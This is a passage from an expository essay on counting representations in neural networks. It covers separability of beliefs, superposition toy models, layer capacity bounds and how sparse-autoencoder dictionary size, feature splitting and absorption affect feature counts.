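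An experimenter can avoid this objection if she can control both beliefs. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) applies an account of causation on which one variable directly causes another if changing the first would change the second while everything else stays fixed. If we remove Clouseau's belief about the train and keep his belief about the hotel inactive, he no longer makes the inference. But we can do that only if the two beliefs are separable, and Ramsey and colleagues deny that beliefs are separable in networks like A. So this test can't replace the search for separable states.

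Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, considers models whose numerical variables correspond to features finer than the concepts people consciously use. According to Ramsey and colleagues, he compares traditional cognitive models to classical mechanics and connectionist models to quantum mechanics. Classical mechanics still describes planets and billiard balls very well, so concepts and beliefs might be good approximate descriptions of what a network does. Ramsey and colleagues prefer a comparison with caloric, the fluid that physicists once thought heat was, which has no counterpart in the modern theory. They admit that choosing between such comparisons is a judgement call.

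An approximate description might identify which concepts a network uses without determining how many representations it has. Suppose a network has one pattern for coffee in a cup and a slightly different one for coffee in a jar. The approximate description lists one representation of coffee, while a more exact description lists two, or a separate one for every situation involving coffee.

Some of this difficulty also arises outside neural networks. Egan points out that if Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also forgets that he unplugged something, so everyday psychology counts beliefs that nobody can lose one at a time. Classical models also have too few data structures to give every belief its own. Their defenders give explicit structures to some core beliefs and treat the rest as dispositions, but Egan says they haven't explained how the two are related. We would therefore have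 to decide, even for a classical model, whether to count data structures or everything the system believes.

### From stored weights to active directions

A network keeps its weights from one input to the next, but it computes new activations for each input. Given "Dogs have fur", the four hidden units of Network A produced the pattern (21, 75, 73, 12), and some critics suggested that this pattern is the network's belief that dogs have fur. Ramsey and colleagues reply that beliefs last, whereas a network has only one activation pattern at a time. You may have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it.

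Other critics proposed that a lasting belief is a disposition to produce a pattern of activation, as sugar is disposed to dissolve even when it is dry. Ramsey and colleagues answer that a network has all its dispositions at once, and nothing distinguishes those that played a part in a particular answer from those that didn't. Egan sees no need for one account to cover both lasting beliefs and currently active ones. A network's weights and history of learning may explain its lasting beliefs, and its current activations may explain its active ones.

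Current activations are enough to explain a single piece of behaviour. Explaining why a model wrote "are" requires states that were active when it wrote the word, whether or not they last. But if a layer's whole activation pattern is one representation, every explanation still posits exactly one representation per layer.

Researchers can count more representations if they treat features as directions, as later work does. An activation vector is then a sum of feature directions, so one pattern can contain several representations, only some of which are active on a given input. Suppose researchers found one direction for "the train is out of service" and another for "the hotel is closed". They could check which was active when a model concluded that the butler was lying, then remove that one and hold the other at zero. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that their networks might contain such a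 hidden discrete code, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument. They thought their critics had to show that such a code was likely.

A belief such as "Dogs have fur" links an animal to an attribute, so finding feature directions for dogs, cats, fur and gills wouldn't by itself reveal separate beliefs. The network also needs to record which animal has which attribute. Millière and Buckner describe evidence that, on some tasks, language models do this by adding a "binding ID" vector to their representations of an entity and its attribute, which links the two. An analyst could then count "Dogs have fur" as one representation, as two (dogs and fur), or as three if the link counts as well.

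A 2023 note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles on interpretability, distinguishes superposition from composition, two ideas that people often confuse under the name "distributed representation". In composition, independent parts combine, as when a network represents a red square by activating one unit for red and another for square. With ten colours and ten shapes, twenty units can represent a hundred combinations. The note treats breaking representations into independent components as necessary for understanding networks, since nobody could study every combination separately. This need is a good reason to look for such components, but it isn't evidence that they exist. It also leaves open whether there is only one correct set of components, which researchers would call canonical units.

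### When a direction counts as a representation

A direction may carry information that the network never uses. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. With the right equipment, someone might work out the word from the ripples, but that doesn't mean the pond represents the word. A probe can even succeed by detecting something that is only correlated with the property it was trained to find. If everything a probe could read counted as a representation, the total would also depend on how many properties researchers trained probes for.

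That is why the network must also use the information. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, ask what it takes for a system to implement a computation over representational vehicles. Their answer relies on causal abstraction, which compares a simple causal model with the detailed workings of a system. For verb agreement, the subject's number might determine the verb in the simple model. A researcher pairs "the subject's number" with part of the network's activations, perhaps the amount along one direction. She then runs the network on "The keys to the cabinet" and copies that amount into a run on "The key to the cabinet". If she chose the right direction and the simple model is correct, the network should give "are" a higher probability than "is".

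Passing this test doesn't settle what the direction represents. Millière and Buckner illustrate the problem with a state in a frog's brain that is caused by flies and sometimes by bees. If the state represents whatever causes it, then it represents "fly or bee" and can never be wrong. But if evolution selected the state for detecting flies, and that function determines what it represents, then a frog that responds to a bee is misrepresenting it as a fly.

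The same approach helps decide whether a model's state represents a plural subject or merely the presence of several things. "Every student" refers to several people but takes a singular verb. Suppose the state is active on this phrase and the model wrongly continues with "are". If the state represents the presence of several things, it was correct and the model used it badly, but if its function is to track plural subjects, the state itself was wrong. The second interpretation seems more plausible if training selected the state because it helped the model predict verbs.

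Millière and Buckner also give a test for such errors. A researcher takes a sentence for which the model chose the wrong verb and applies a probe to the model's activations. If the subject is singular but the probe reads "plural", she changes the activations until it reads "singular", leaving other information intact, and lets the model continue. If the model now chooses the singular verb, that is evidence that it had misrepresented the subject, though other explanations remain possible. If the probe read "singular" from the start, the error probably arose elsewhere.

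The appeal to function makes a count of representations depend on why a network's directions are there, as well as what they do. Millière and Buckner think that training on text puts strong pressure on a model to track grammar. It is less clear that this training gives any state the function of tracking the world outside the text. They cite an argument by Mollo and Millière that later training, particularly on human preferences, can select states for that function. If so, a direction might come to represent a fact about dogs only after the later training, even if the direction stayed the same.

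None of these tests determines how finely to divide what a network represents. A single direction for all plural subjects could pass every test, and so could two directions, one for regular plurals and one for irregular plurals. One analyst would then count one representation where another counted two.

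## How many features a layer can hold

If features are directions and the directions are all at right angles, a layer can hold at most one feature per dimension. Superposition raises this limit by an amount that depends on how many features are active at once, how much error is acceptable and how the features are read back.

### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues studied superposition in networks small enough to inspect completely, using features they made up themselves. Each input is a list x of m numbers, one per feature. Each number is 0 with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses x into d numbers, where d is smaller than m, and then tries to recover it:

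h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here h is the activation vector, and column i of the matrix W is the direction Wᵢ of feature i. Multiplying h by Wᵀ, which is W with its rows and columns exchanged, reads each feature back along its own direction. The network then adds a bias bᵢ to each reading and applies ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the total error

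L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

where the importance Iᵢ sets how much an error on feature i costs.

The network that had to fit five features into two dimensions stored only two of them when they were dense, or active most of the time. At 80% sparsity, where each feature is active on a fifth of the inputs, it stored four, arranged in two pairs with exactly opposite directions in each pair. At 90% sparsity it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The number of features stored rose with sparsity, although the layer stayed the same size.

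Changing how often a single feature occurs can also change how many features a layer represents. Elhage and colleagues trained a network on five equally important features, each active on 5% of inputs, and the features' directions formed a regular pentagon. As they made one feature rarer, the other four moved closer to it. When it became rare enough, the network stopped representing it, and the other four formed two pairs of opposite directions.

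Features are easiest to count in this toy model because the researchers chose them and can read their directions off W. A column with a length near 1 means the feature is stored, and a length near 0 means it was dropped. Researchers need another rule to count features whose columns have lengths in between. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which uses the same toy model, computes an effective number of features from all the lengths together. It calls a representation partial if the network has dropped some features and full if it has kept them all.

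### How ReLU filters out interference

The overlap of two directions of length 1 is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. An active feature interferes with the reading of any feature it overlaps with.

Consider inputs on which one feature is active at strength 1 and the others are absent. Without ReLU or a bias, the error over all such inputs is

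Σ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)².

With both, it is

Σ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(|Wᵢ|² + bᵢ))² + Σ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)².

In each formula, the first sum is the error on the active feature, and the second, over all pairs of different features, is the interference. Without ReLU, an overlap of −0.5 adds as much interference as one of 0.5, because both are squared. Elhage and colleagues note that a network without ReLU never benefits from storing more features than it has dimensions. ReLU turns negative readings into zeros, so negative overlap adds no interference as long as only one feature is active, which is why opposite pairs work so well.

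A pentagon also has positive overlaps. If its five directions have length 1, each has an overlap of 0.31 with each of its two neighbours and −0.81 with each of the other two. When one feature is active at strength 1, ReLU sets both readings of −0.81 to zero, but each neighbour's reading is still 0.31. A bias of −0.31 would bring those readings to zero too, but it would also reduce the active feature's reading to 0.69. The trained networks had a slightly negative bias, and their directions were a little longer than 1, which compensated for it.

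ReLU can't correct the errors on every input with several active features, so sparsity also matters. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two features share one neuron. Each feature is either 0 or 1, and the neuron's output is h = x₁ − x₂. ReLU(h) gives the value of the first feature, and ReLU(−h) gives the value of the second. Both values are correct unless both features are active, in which case h is 0, the same as when neither is active.

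If each feature is active independently with probability p, both are active with probability p². An input with both active produces two errors, so the expected error is 2p². A network that stores only one feature and always reads the other as 0 has an expected error of p.

| Probability that a feature is active | Error when both share the neuron | Error when one is dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
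| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.01 |

Sharing is better whenever p is below one half, and its advantage grows as the features become rarer.

### Nearly perpendicular directions

A space with many dimensions can hold far more nearly perpendicular directions than exactly perpendicular ones. The usual source for this claim is the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, by which any m points can be mapped into a space with a number of dimensions proportional to (log m)/ε² while the distances between them stay almost the same. Here ε sets how much the distances may change. Applying the lemma to m perpendicular directions gives m directions whose overlaps are all close to zero.

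*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives a short proof that random directions are good enough. Each direction comes from d coin flips, with 1/√d for heads and −1/√d for tails. The overlap of two such directions is the average of d random signs, which mostly cancel. The probability that its size exceeds a limit μ is at most 2exp(−dμ²/2). With m directions there are fewer than m²/2 pairs, so the probability that any pair exceeds the limit is less than m²exp(−dμ²/2).

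By this formula, about 6,450 dimensions are enough for a million directions with every overlap below 0.1, with at most a 1% chance of failure. For a billion directions, about 9,210 are enough. A thousand times as many directions therefore require less than 1.5 times as many dimensions. This is what people mean when they say a layer can hold exponentially many features.

However, small overlaps add up when many features are active. If ten features are active at strength 1 and each has an overlap of 0.1 with an eleventh, they add 1 to its reading, as much as the eleventh feature would add if it were active at strength 1. Keeping every overlap below ε/k is enough to keep the total interference below ε when k features are active. With ε/k in place of μ, the number of dimensions needed grows with k² as well as with log m.

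### Stored and readable

Garg and colleagues separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation means the activation vector is a weighted sum of feature directions, as in the toy model. Linear accessibility means each feature also has a linear probe, a fixed list of d numbers. Multiplying each number in the activation vector by the matching number in the probe and adding the products must give the feature's strength to within ε, for every input with at most k active features.

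They illustrate the difference with the features "cat" and "happy". Suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has (0.6, 0.8), so their overlap is 0.6. A text about a happy cat gives the activation vector (1.6, 0.8). Reading this vector along the direction for "cat" gives 1.6 instead of the correct value, 1. The probe (1, −0.75) gives exactly 1, because the probe is perpendicular to the direction for "happy". So each feature has two vectors, one for writing it into the layer and one for reading it out.

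Each probe has to be nearly perpendicular to the directions of the other features. Garg and colleagues show that the feature directions can all point almost the same way and still be readable, unless the lengths of the vectors are restricted. An analyst who merged directions because they looked alike might therefore count too few features.

How many dimensions the layer needs for m features depends on the kind of decoder. If any decoder is allowed, a number of dimensions proportional to

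k log(m/k)

is enough. This result comes from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a signal from few measurements when most of its entries are zero. The decoder considers every combination of feature strengths that would produce the activation vector and picks the one with the smallest total strength, ignoring signs. No fixed weighted sum can carry out that search. If the decoder has to be linear, a number proportional to

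k² log m

is enough, and the layer needs at least a number proportional to (k²/log k) log(m/k). The linear bounds also depend on the error allowed. Doubling the number of active features roughly doubles the dimensions that suffice for the unrestricted decoder, but it quadruples those that suffice for the linear one.

The proof that linear decoding needs so many dimensions assumes that the layer has fewer. Any large group of features must then include a pair in which one feature changes the other's reading by more than ε/k. Since every large group includes such a pair, there are many of them, and some probe must respond this strongly to at least 2k other features. At least k of those push its reading in the same direction. If an input has only k of these features active, all at full strength, the reading is off by more than ε, so decoding fails on that input.

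These two kinds of decoder can give very different counts for the same layer. Suppose, for illustration, that d equals k² log m for a linear decoder and k log(m/k) for an unrestricted one, with no other constants. A layer with 1,000 dimensions and ten active features could then hold about 22,000 features with a linear decoder and about 10⁴⁴ with an unrestricted one.

A single neuron shared by two features is a small example of the same ambiguity. Shi and colleagues score a decoder by the share of a feature's variance it accounts for. When each feature is active on 1% of inputs, the ReLU decoder scores about 0.99. The best linear decoder scores 0.5 no matter how rare the features are. If a feature counts as stored only when the decoder scores at least 0.95, the neuron stores two features under the ReLU decoder and none under the linear one.

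A layer can hold any number of features if there is no limit on decoding or precision. One neuron could hold four yes-or-no features as the digits of a single number, so that 0.1011 means all but the second are present, and more digits would hold more features. A maximum therefore requires some assumption about how precisely the network can set and read its activations.

Linear accessibility is the more relevant standard for counting representations, because the network has to use what it represents. Each neuron in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum, so a linearly accessible feature is available to it immediately. A feature that only a search can recover would need further processing first.

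Neurons also apply a bias and a function such as ReLU, but Garg and colleagues prove that this doesn't substantially increase the number of features a layer can hold. The shared neuron worked only because of ReLU, but it fails if two features may be active at once. Garg and colleagues rule it out in that case because they require the decoder to work on every input with up to k active features. Shi and colleagues instead average over inputs, so a rare failure barely lowers the score.

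### Estimates for real models

*Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026), a single-author preprint, estimates how many nearly perpendicular directions fit in real language models. The estimate depends on how much overlap a model tolerates. Guha derives this tolerance, ε, from the token embeddings, the vectors for the words and word pieces in the model's vocabulary. He scales the vectors to length 1, measures the overlap between every pair, and sets ε at the mean plus two standard deviations. For Llama 2 7B, an older open model from Meta with 4,096 dimensions, this gives 0.0645.

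The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, rearranged, gives the number of directions as

m = exp(dε²/C).

With C = 8, the best proven value Guha found, the lemma gives about 8 directions for Llama 2 7B. With C = 3.03, which he fitted to the overlaps of randomly generated vectors, it gives 277. He points out that both are far below the model's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. They are also far below 4,096, the number of directions that fit with no overlap, so neither can be the true maximum. The lemma gives a number of directions that is sure to fit, but a good arrangement may fit more.

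Guha therefore used an optimisation program to push sets of 2,000 to 32,000 directions as far apart as it could, in spaces of up to 4,096 dimensions. The results fitted a different formula much better:

m = d × exp(dε²/C), with C = 1.29.

Its average error on these results was about 8%, compared with 975% for the standard formula. A version with four fitted constants did slightly better and gives about 40 million directions for Llama 2 7B.

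That estimate of 40 million depends heavily on which formula is used. Both formulas fit the experiments well, but the one with a single constant gives about 2.2 billion for the same model, more than fifty times as many. The largest experiment had 32,000 directions, so even the lower estimate extrapolates more than a thousandfold beyond the data.

The vocabulary is also a weaker test of the standard formula than it seems. The formula requires every pair of directions to stay within the tolerance, but Guha chose his tolerance so that related tokens, such as "cat" and "cats", would exceed it. The 32,000 embeddings therefore don't show that 32,000 directions fit within an overlap of 0.0645.

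The estimates are extremely sensitive to the tolerance. At 8,192 dimensions, increasing it from 0.05 to 0.09 raises the estimate from 2.4 × 10⁸ to 2.0 × 10¹⁴. Among real models of that width, Llama 2 70B has a measured tolerance of 0.0996 and an estimated capacity of about 8 × 10¹⁵, while the later Llama 3.1 70B has a tolerance of 0.0441 and an estimated capacity of about 4.4 × 10⁷. It is hard to believe that the newer model can hold nearly 200 million times fewer features.

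Guha acknowledges much of this. He calls the two-standard-deviation threshold a heuristic, and says that absolute capacities are unreliable but comparisons between models are informative. The gap between the two Llama models is a reason to doubt the comparisons too. He also treats it as a hypothesis that features can overlap as much as token embeddings do. He leaves out many smaller models because their embeddings overlap so much that the formula gives meaningless results, such as 2 × 10²⁰ directions in 2,048 dimensions.

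Guha's formulas don't include the number of active features, which Garg and colleagues found so important. With an overlap of 0.0645, sixteen active features could together change another feature's reading by as much as 1.03. So even if all 40 million directions are nearly perpendicular, a linear decoder that reads along them could make large errors when sixteen features are active.

### Capacity and use

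Even a layer's exact capacity would give only an upper limit on how many features it holds. Guha stresses that his 40 million directions are geometrically possible, but that the model may not have learned that many features or be able to use them. The toy network stored only two dense features, although its layer had room for five.

A layer can also hold more features than the next layer can read separately. As Garg and colleagues note, a layer with d neurons takes only d weighted sums of its input. It can't pick out exponentially many features one by one, so later layers must do something else with them.

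A layer can store exponentially many features if few are active at once, but computing new features is more demanding. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Adler and Shavit on networks that compute combinations of two features, such as "the subject is plural and the sentence is a question". If a type of network with d neurons per layer, a fixed number of layers and fixed precision must be able to compute any list of such combinations in any order, the list can contain at most a number proportional to d²/log d. A network designed for one particular list may exceed this limit.

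A layer can also hold very many features that are readable but unused. Shi and colleagues report a proof by Hänni and others that suitable random networks make every combination of two features approximately readable without any training. With 1,000 features, that gives 499,500 pairs, none of which the untrained network has learned to use.

Capacity can therefore rule out an explanation only if that explanation requires more features than the layer can hold. Even the millions of features that researchers have extracted from some language models may fit in a single layer. The rival explanations of verb agreement require only one or two representations, so a layer with thousands of dimensions has ample room for them.

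## How dictionary size sets the number of features found

To count the features in a layer, researchers have to extract them, often with a sparse autoencoder. They choose how many directions the autoencoder will have before they train it, so the number of features they find depends partly on that choice.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation vector h into one number for each of the SAE's units, which researchers call latents. For latent i this number is

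fᵢ = ReLU(Eᵢ·h + aᵢ),

where Eᵢ is a learned list of weights and aᵢ is a learned constant. The latent is active if fᵢ is above zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation vector from the active latents:

h′ = c + f₁D₁ + f₂D₂ + … + fₙDₙ.

Here Dᵢ is the direction of latent i and c is a constant vector. The n directions make up the dictionary, and n is the dictionary size.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, train an SAE to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

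L = |h − h′|² + λ Σ fᵢ|Dᵢ|.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, weighted by λ, which grows with the total strength of the active latents. It includes the factor |Dᵢ|, the length of the direction, because otherwise training could lower the penalty without changing h′ by making every fᵢ small and every Dᵢ long.

The penalty depends on how strongly the latents activate because training works by small adjustments, and the number of active latents changes only in jumps. Still, a higher λ generally lowers L0, the average number of latents active on one input. A TopK SAE instead keeps only the k strongest latents active on each input, so the researcher sets the number of active latents as directly as the dictionary size.

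*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) uses a simple encoder because stronger methods, which search for the best combination of directions for each activation vector, might recover features that the network itself can't access. An SAE's encoder has about the same power as one of the network's own layers, so it is less likely to add such features to the count.

### From 512 latents to 34 million

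Bricken and colleagues studied a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 latents (one per neuron) to 131,072 (256 per neuron). Eight months later, Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on each token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

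Many latents in the larger dictionaries were dead, which Templeton and colleagues defined as staying at zero over a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Dictionary size | Dead latents | Latents in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 11.7 million |

The dictionary grew 32-fold, but the number of latents in use grew only about 11-fold. That number also depends on the sample, because a latent for something that appears once in 100 million tokens would probably look dead. The training method also causes some dead latents. In the same year, another team changed the method and trained a dictionary of 16 million latents, few of them dead, on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4.

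Templeton and colleagues also asked which dictionary size gives the lowest loss for a given amount of computing power. The best size rose steadily as computing power increased. If a researcher picks the dictionary size this way, the number of features she finds depends on her computing power as well as on the model.

### Eight dictionaries for one layer

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. Its activation vectors have 768 dimensions. The last column of the table shows how well the model predicts text when h′ replaces h. A score of 1 means it predicts as well as it does with the original activations, and 0 means it predicts as badly as it does with every activation set to zero.

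| Dictionary size | L0 | Reconstruction error | Prediction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 0.915 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 0.942 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 0.955 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 0.965 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 0.971 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 0.975 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 0.978 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 0.980 |

From top to bottom, the dictionary grows 128-fold and the error falls from 2.72 to 1.14. Each doubling lowers the error by less than the one before, but it is still falling at the largest size. This does not rule out a fixed number of features. The layer could hold more than 98,304, or the error could keep falling after the dictionary has room for all of them, because spare latents fit the same features more closely.

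L0 stays between 35 and 44 across all eight SAEs. The largest dictionary yields 128 times as many features as the smallest if we count all latents, but only about 1.25 times as many if we count active latents. The steadiness of L0 isn't purely a fact about GPT-2 Small, because Leask and colleagues trained every SAE with the same λ, and a different λ would have given different values.

### Why latents split

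In feature splitting, one latent in a small dictionary is replaced by several narrower latents in a larger one. Bricken and colleagues found a clear example in base64, a way of encoding computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. In a dictionary of 512 latents, one latent was active on all base64 text. There were three base64 latents in a dictionary of 4,096 and many more in one of 16,384.

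Two of the three latents were easy to tell apart, because one responded mostly to letters and the other mostly to digits. The third puzzled Bricken and colleagues until they noticed that it responded to base64 strings that encode ordinary text. The digit latent also raised the probability of digits much less than the others did. This fits the model's vocabulary, which joins neighbouring digits into one token, so a single-digit token is never followed by another digit. The narrower latents therefore corresponded to real differences in what the model did.

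Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an SAE with an unlimited dictionary size would return an ideal set of "true features", many of them in tight clusters of similar directions. A small dictionary would summarise each cluster with one latent. If so, they thought finding the correct number of features would matter less than it first seems, since a smaller dictionary would still give a fair summary. But the number would matter a great deal when comparing explanations, because one researcher could list a single base64 representation where another listed three.

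Bricken and colleagues found separate latents for the word "the" in different kinds of technical writing. Till (2024) suggests in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* that the model may instead have one feature for "the" and another for each topic, and that the SAE learns latents for common combinations of them. A larger dictionary has room for more combinations, so its latents look more specific even if the model has no such specific features.

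Under both accounts, latents should become narrower as dictionaries grow, so this splitting alone doesn't favour either. Till proposes checking whether the direction for "the" in mathematical prose is roughly the sum of a direction for "the" and a direction for mathematical prose. If this held in many cases, splitting would look more like a product of the SAE than a sign of true features.

A commenter on Till's post describes an extreme case in which an SAE with unlimited latents and data could have a separate latent for every possible input. It would reconstruct each input perfectly with only one active latent, but its latents would show nothing about what the inputs have in common. Till doubts that a simple encoder could keep a latent from also responding to nearby inputs. Even so, researchers can't determine from the loss alone when to stop adding latents.

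### New latents and finer ones

Splitting can't account for everything a larger dictionary adds. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask added latents from a 1,536-latent SAE, one at a time, to a 768-latent SAE. A latent that lowers the reconstruction error probably carries information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that raises it probably duplicates information already there.

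They also measured the cosine similarity between each latent's direction and the closest direction in the smaller dictionary. They called a latent novel if this similarity was at most 0.7, and a reconstruction latent otherwise.

| | Adding it lowers the error | Adding it raises the error |
|---|---|---|
| 657 novel latents | 628 | 29 |
| 879 reconstruction latents | 281 | 598 |

One novel latent responded to the phrase "make sure". The closest latents in the smaller dictionary responded to words such as "suggest", "surely" and "protect", with overlaps of 0.30 to 0.35. Adding all 657 novel latents at once lowered the error by almost 10%. When Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of the same size, 94% of latents had a counterpart by the same test, so variation between training runs can explain only a small part of the 657.

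The count of 657 is less reliable than the finding that novel latents exist. Bussmann and Leask call their threshold somewhat arbitrary, and almost a third of the reconstruction latents also lowered the error. Leask and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.4 worked better for Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google.

Reconstruction latents can replace their counterparts in the smaller dictionary. Leask and colleagues linked every pair of latents whose overlap exceeded the threshold and swapped whole linked groups at once. Adding novel latents raised L0, the number of active latents, while swapping in the finer reconstruction latents almost always lowered it, because each input needed fewer of them. These opposite effects help explain why L0 barely changes across the eight dictionaries.

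Bussmann and Leask also built what they called Frankenstein's SAE by collecting novel latents from dictionaries of increasing size and then retraining the decoder. With 40,214 latents, it had a lower error than the ordinary SAE with 98,304, but far more of its latents were active at once. A version with 10,485 latents had about 110 active on average, compared with about 44 for an ordinary SAE with 12,288. Which SAE is simpler therefore depends on whether one counts all the latents or only the active ones. Bussmann and Leask weren't sure that having few active latents is valuable in itself. It may only be a rough sign that people will be able to interpret the latents.

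### Colours and shapes

Leask and colleagues illustrate the conflict between the two counts with an imaginary network that represents coloured shapes. Each input is a circle, square or triangle coloured red, green or blue. A small SAE might learn six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two of them. A larger SAE might learn nine, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one.

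| Dictionary | Latents in total | Latents active on each input |
|---|---|---|
| Colours and shapes separately | 6 | 2 |
| Every combination | 9 | 1 |

Both dictionaries describe the same nine inputs without error. The dictionary with six latents is more parsimonious if we count every latent it contains, but the one with nine is more parsimonious if we count only the latents active on each input. To explain why the network called one picture a blue square, we would posit two representations using the six-latent dictionary and one using the nine-latent dictionary.

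The conflict widens if each shape can also be small, medium or large. A dictionary with a separate latent for each value of each property needs 9 latents, with 3 active at a time. A dictionary with a latent for every combination of colour, shape and size needs 27, with 1 active. One that combines colour with shape but keeps size separate needs 12, with 2 active. Ranking the three dictionaries by total latents therefore gives the opposite order to ranking them by active latents. A measure in bits can take both numbers into account, but it has to set how much weight to give each.

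The loss is lower with the nine combinations if the SAE has enough latents for them. Suppose the colour directions are at right angles to the shape directions and all have length 1. With six latents, a blue square has a penalty of λ × (1 + 1) = 2λ. With nine, the direction for "blue square" is the sum of the directions for "blue" and "square" and has length √2, so the penalty is about 1.41λ. The reconstruction is perfect in both cases, so training can lower the loss by learning combinations, even if the network represents colour and shape separately. This is composition, in which one latent stands for several features.

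Till points out that composition can also make an SAE miss rare features. Suppose λ is 0.1, two common features occur together on 20% of inputs, and a third feature occurs on 1%. Suppose also that all three directions have length 1 and are at right angles. A latent for the common pair then lowers the average loss by about 0.011, while a latent for the rare feature lowers it by about 0.009. An SAE with room for only one more latent would get a lower loss by learning the pair, so it could list the pair as a feature and leave out a real one.

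The six-latent description of the coloured shapes allows fewer arrangements of directions than the nine-latent one. It adds a colour to a shape, so "blue square" plus "red circle" must equal "blue circle" plus "red square", and other equations like this must hold too. Nine separate directions could point anywhere. If researchers measured the nine directions and found that the equations held, they would have evidence for separate colours and shapes. That evidence would come from the pattern among the directions, not the number of latents, just as the evidence for thirst came from fixed proportions in the rat's behaviour.

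### The parts of "Einstein"

To look for composition in a real model, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the directions of the first. The meta-SAE rewrites each direction as a sum of meta-latents. They applied one with 2,304 meta-latents to the GPT-2 Small dictionary of 49,152 latents, and about 4 meta-latents were active for each latent.

One latent in the dictionary responded to Albert Einstein. Its meta-latents included scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

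People can find sense in almost any list of words, so Leask and colleagues tested whether these lists were informative. They gave GPT-4o-mini, another language model, descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the matching latent from five. It was right for 73% of a sample of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs of about the same size, which suggests that the larger dictionary had partly recombined features that smaller ones had already found.

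The meta-SAE explained only about 55% of the variance in the latents' directions, so the breakdown was incomplete. The rest may be noise, or it may include whatever sets Einstein apart from other famous German scientists. If the model uses that remainder to predict "relativity", for example, then the listed parts leave out some of what "Einstein" represents. The meta-SAE also has its own sparsity limit and dictionary size, so a different size might have given different parts.

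Leask and colleagues use these results to test whether SAEs find canonical units, meaning a unique and complete set of units that can't be divided into smaller parts. The novel latents show that smaller dictionaries are incomplete, and the meta-latents show that many latents in a large dictionary can be divided. Training a larger SAE to fill the gaps therefore tends to add more composite latents, so they conclude that no single dictionary size is likely to give canonical units.

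Leask and colleagues' results undermine using any one dictionary's size as the number of features in a layer. Canonical units may still exist. The researchers say they are uncertain about this, and they studied only two language models and no dictionaries with millions of entries.

They recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, makes this easier because it includes dictionaries of several sizes. The best size may differ between tasks. Leask and colleagues tested how well a single latent could classify texts, for instance by language or by whether a review was positive. Accuracy rose with dictionary size on some datasets but not on others.

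### A latent that misses the word "short"

A latent can also fail to activate on some inputs where it should. Bricken and colleagues noticed that their main latent for Arabic script was inactive on the prefix meaning "the", and a different Arabic latent was active instead. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) identified a cause of such failures by studying how SAEs represent the first letter of a word.

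They asked Gemma 2 2B to name the first letter of words and examined its activations with SAEs from Gemma Scope. In one dictionary of about 16,000 latents, latent 6510 seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on most words that start with S, but not on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to forms of the word "short", was active there instead.

Latent 1085 carried the missing information. Chanin and colleagues had trained a probe to detect words that start with S, which gave them a direction for that property. Latent 1085 had only about a fifth as much overlap with this direction as latent 6510, but it activated about five times as strongly on "short", so it contributed about the same amount. Setting latent 1085 to zero had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. When they first removed the "starts with S" direction from latent 1085, setting the latent to zero made little difference.

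Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. It can happen when one feature implies another, as "short" implies "starts with S". Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for "short", with both of length 1 and at right angles. The word "short" then gives the activation vector s + t. Chanin and colleagues consider SAEs in which the general latent has the direction s and the specific latent has the direction t + δs, where δ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much is absorbed. On the word "short", the general latent has strength 1 − δ and the specific latent has strength 1, so the reconstruction is

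(1 − δ)s + (t + δs) = s + t.

The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, but the total strength of the two latents is 2 − δ.

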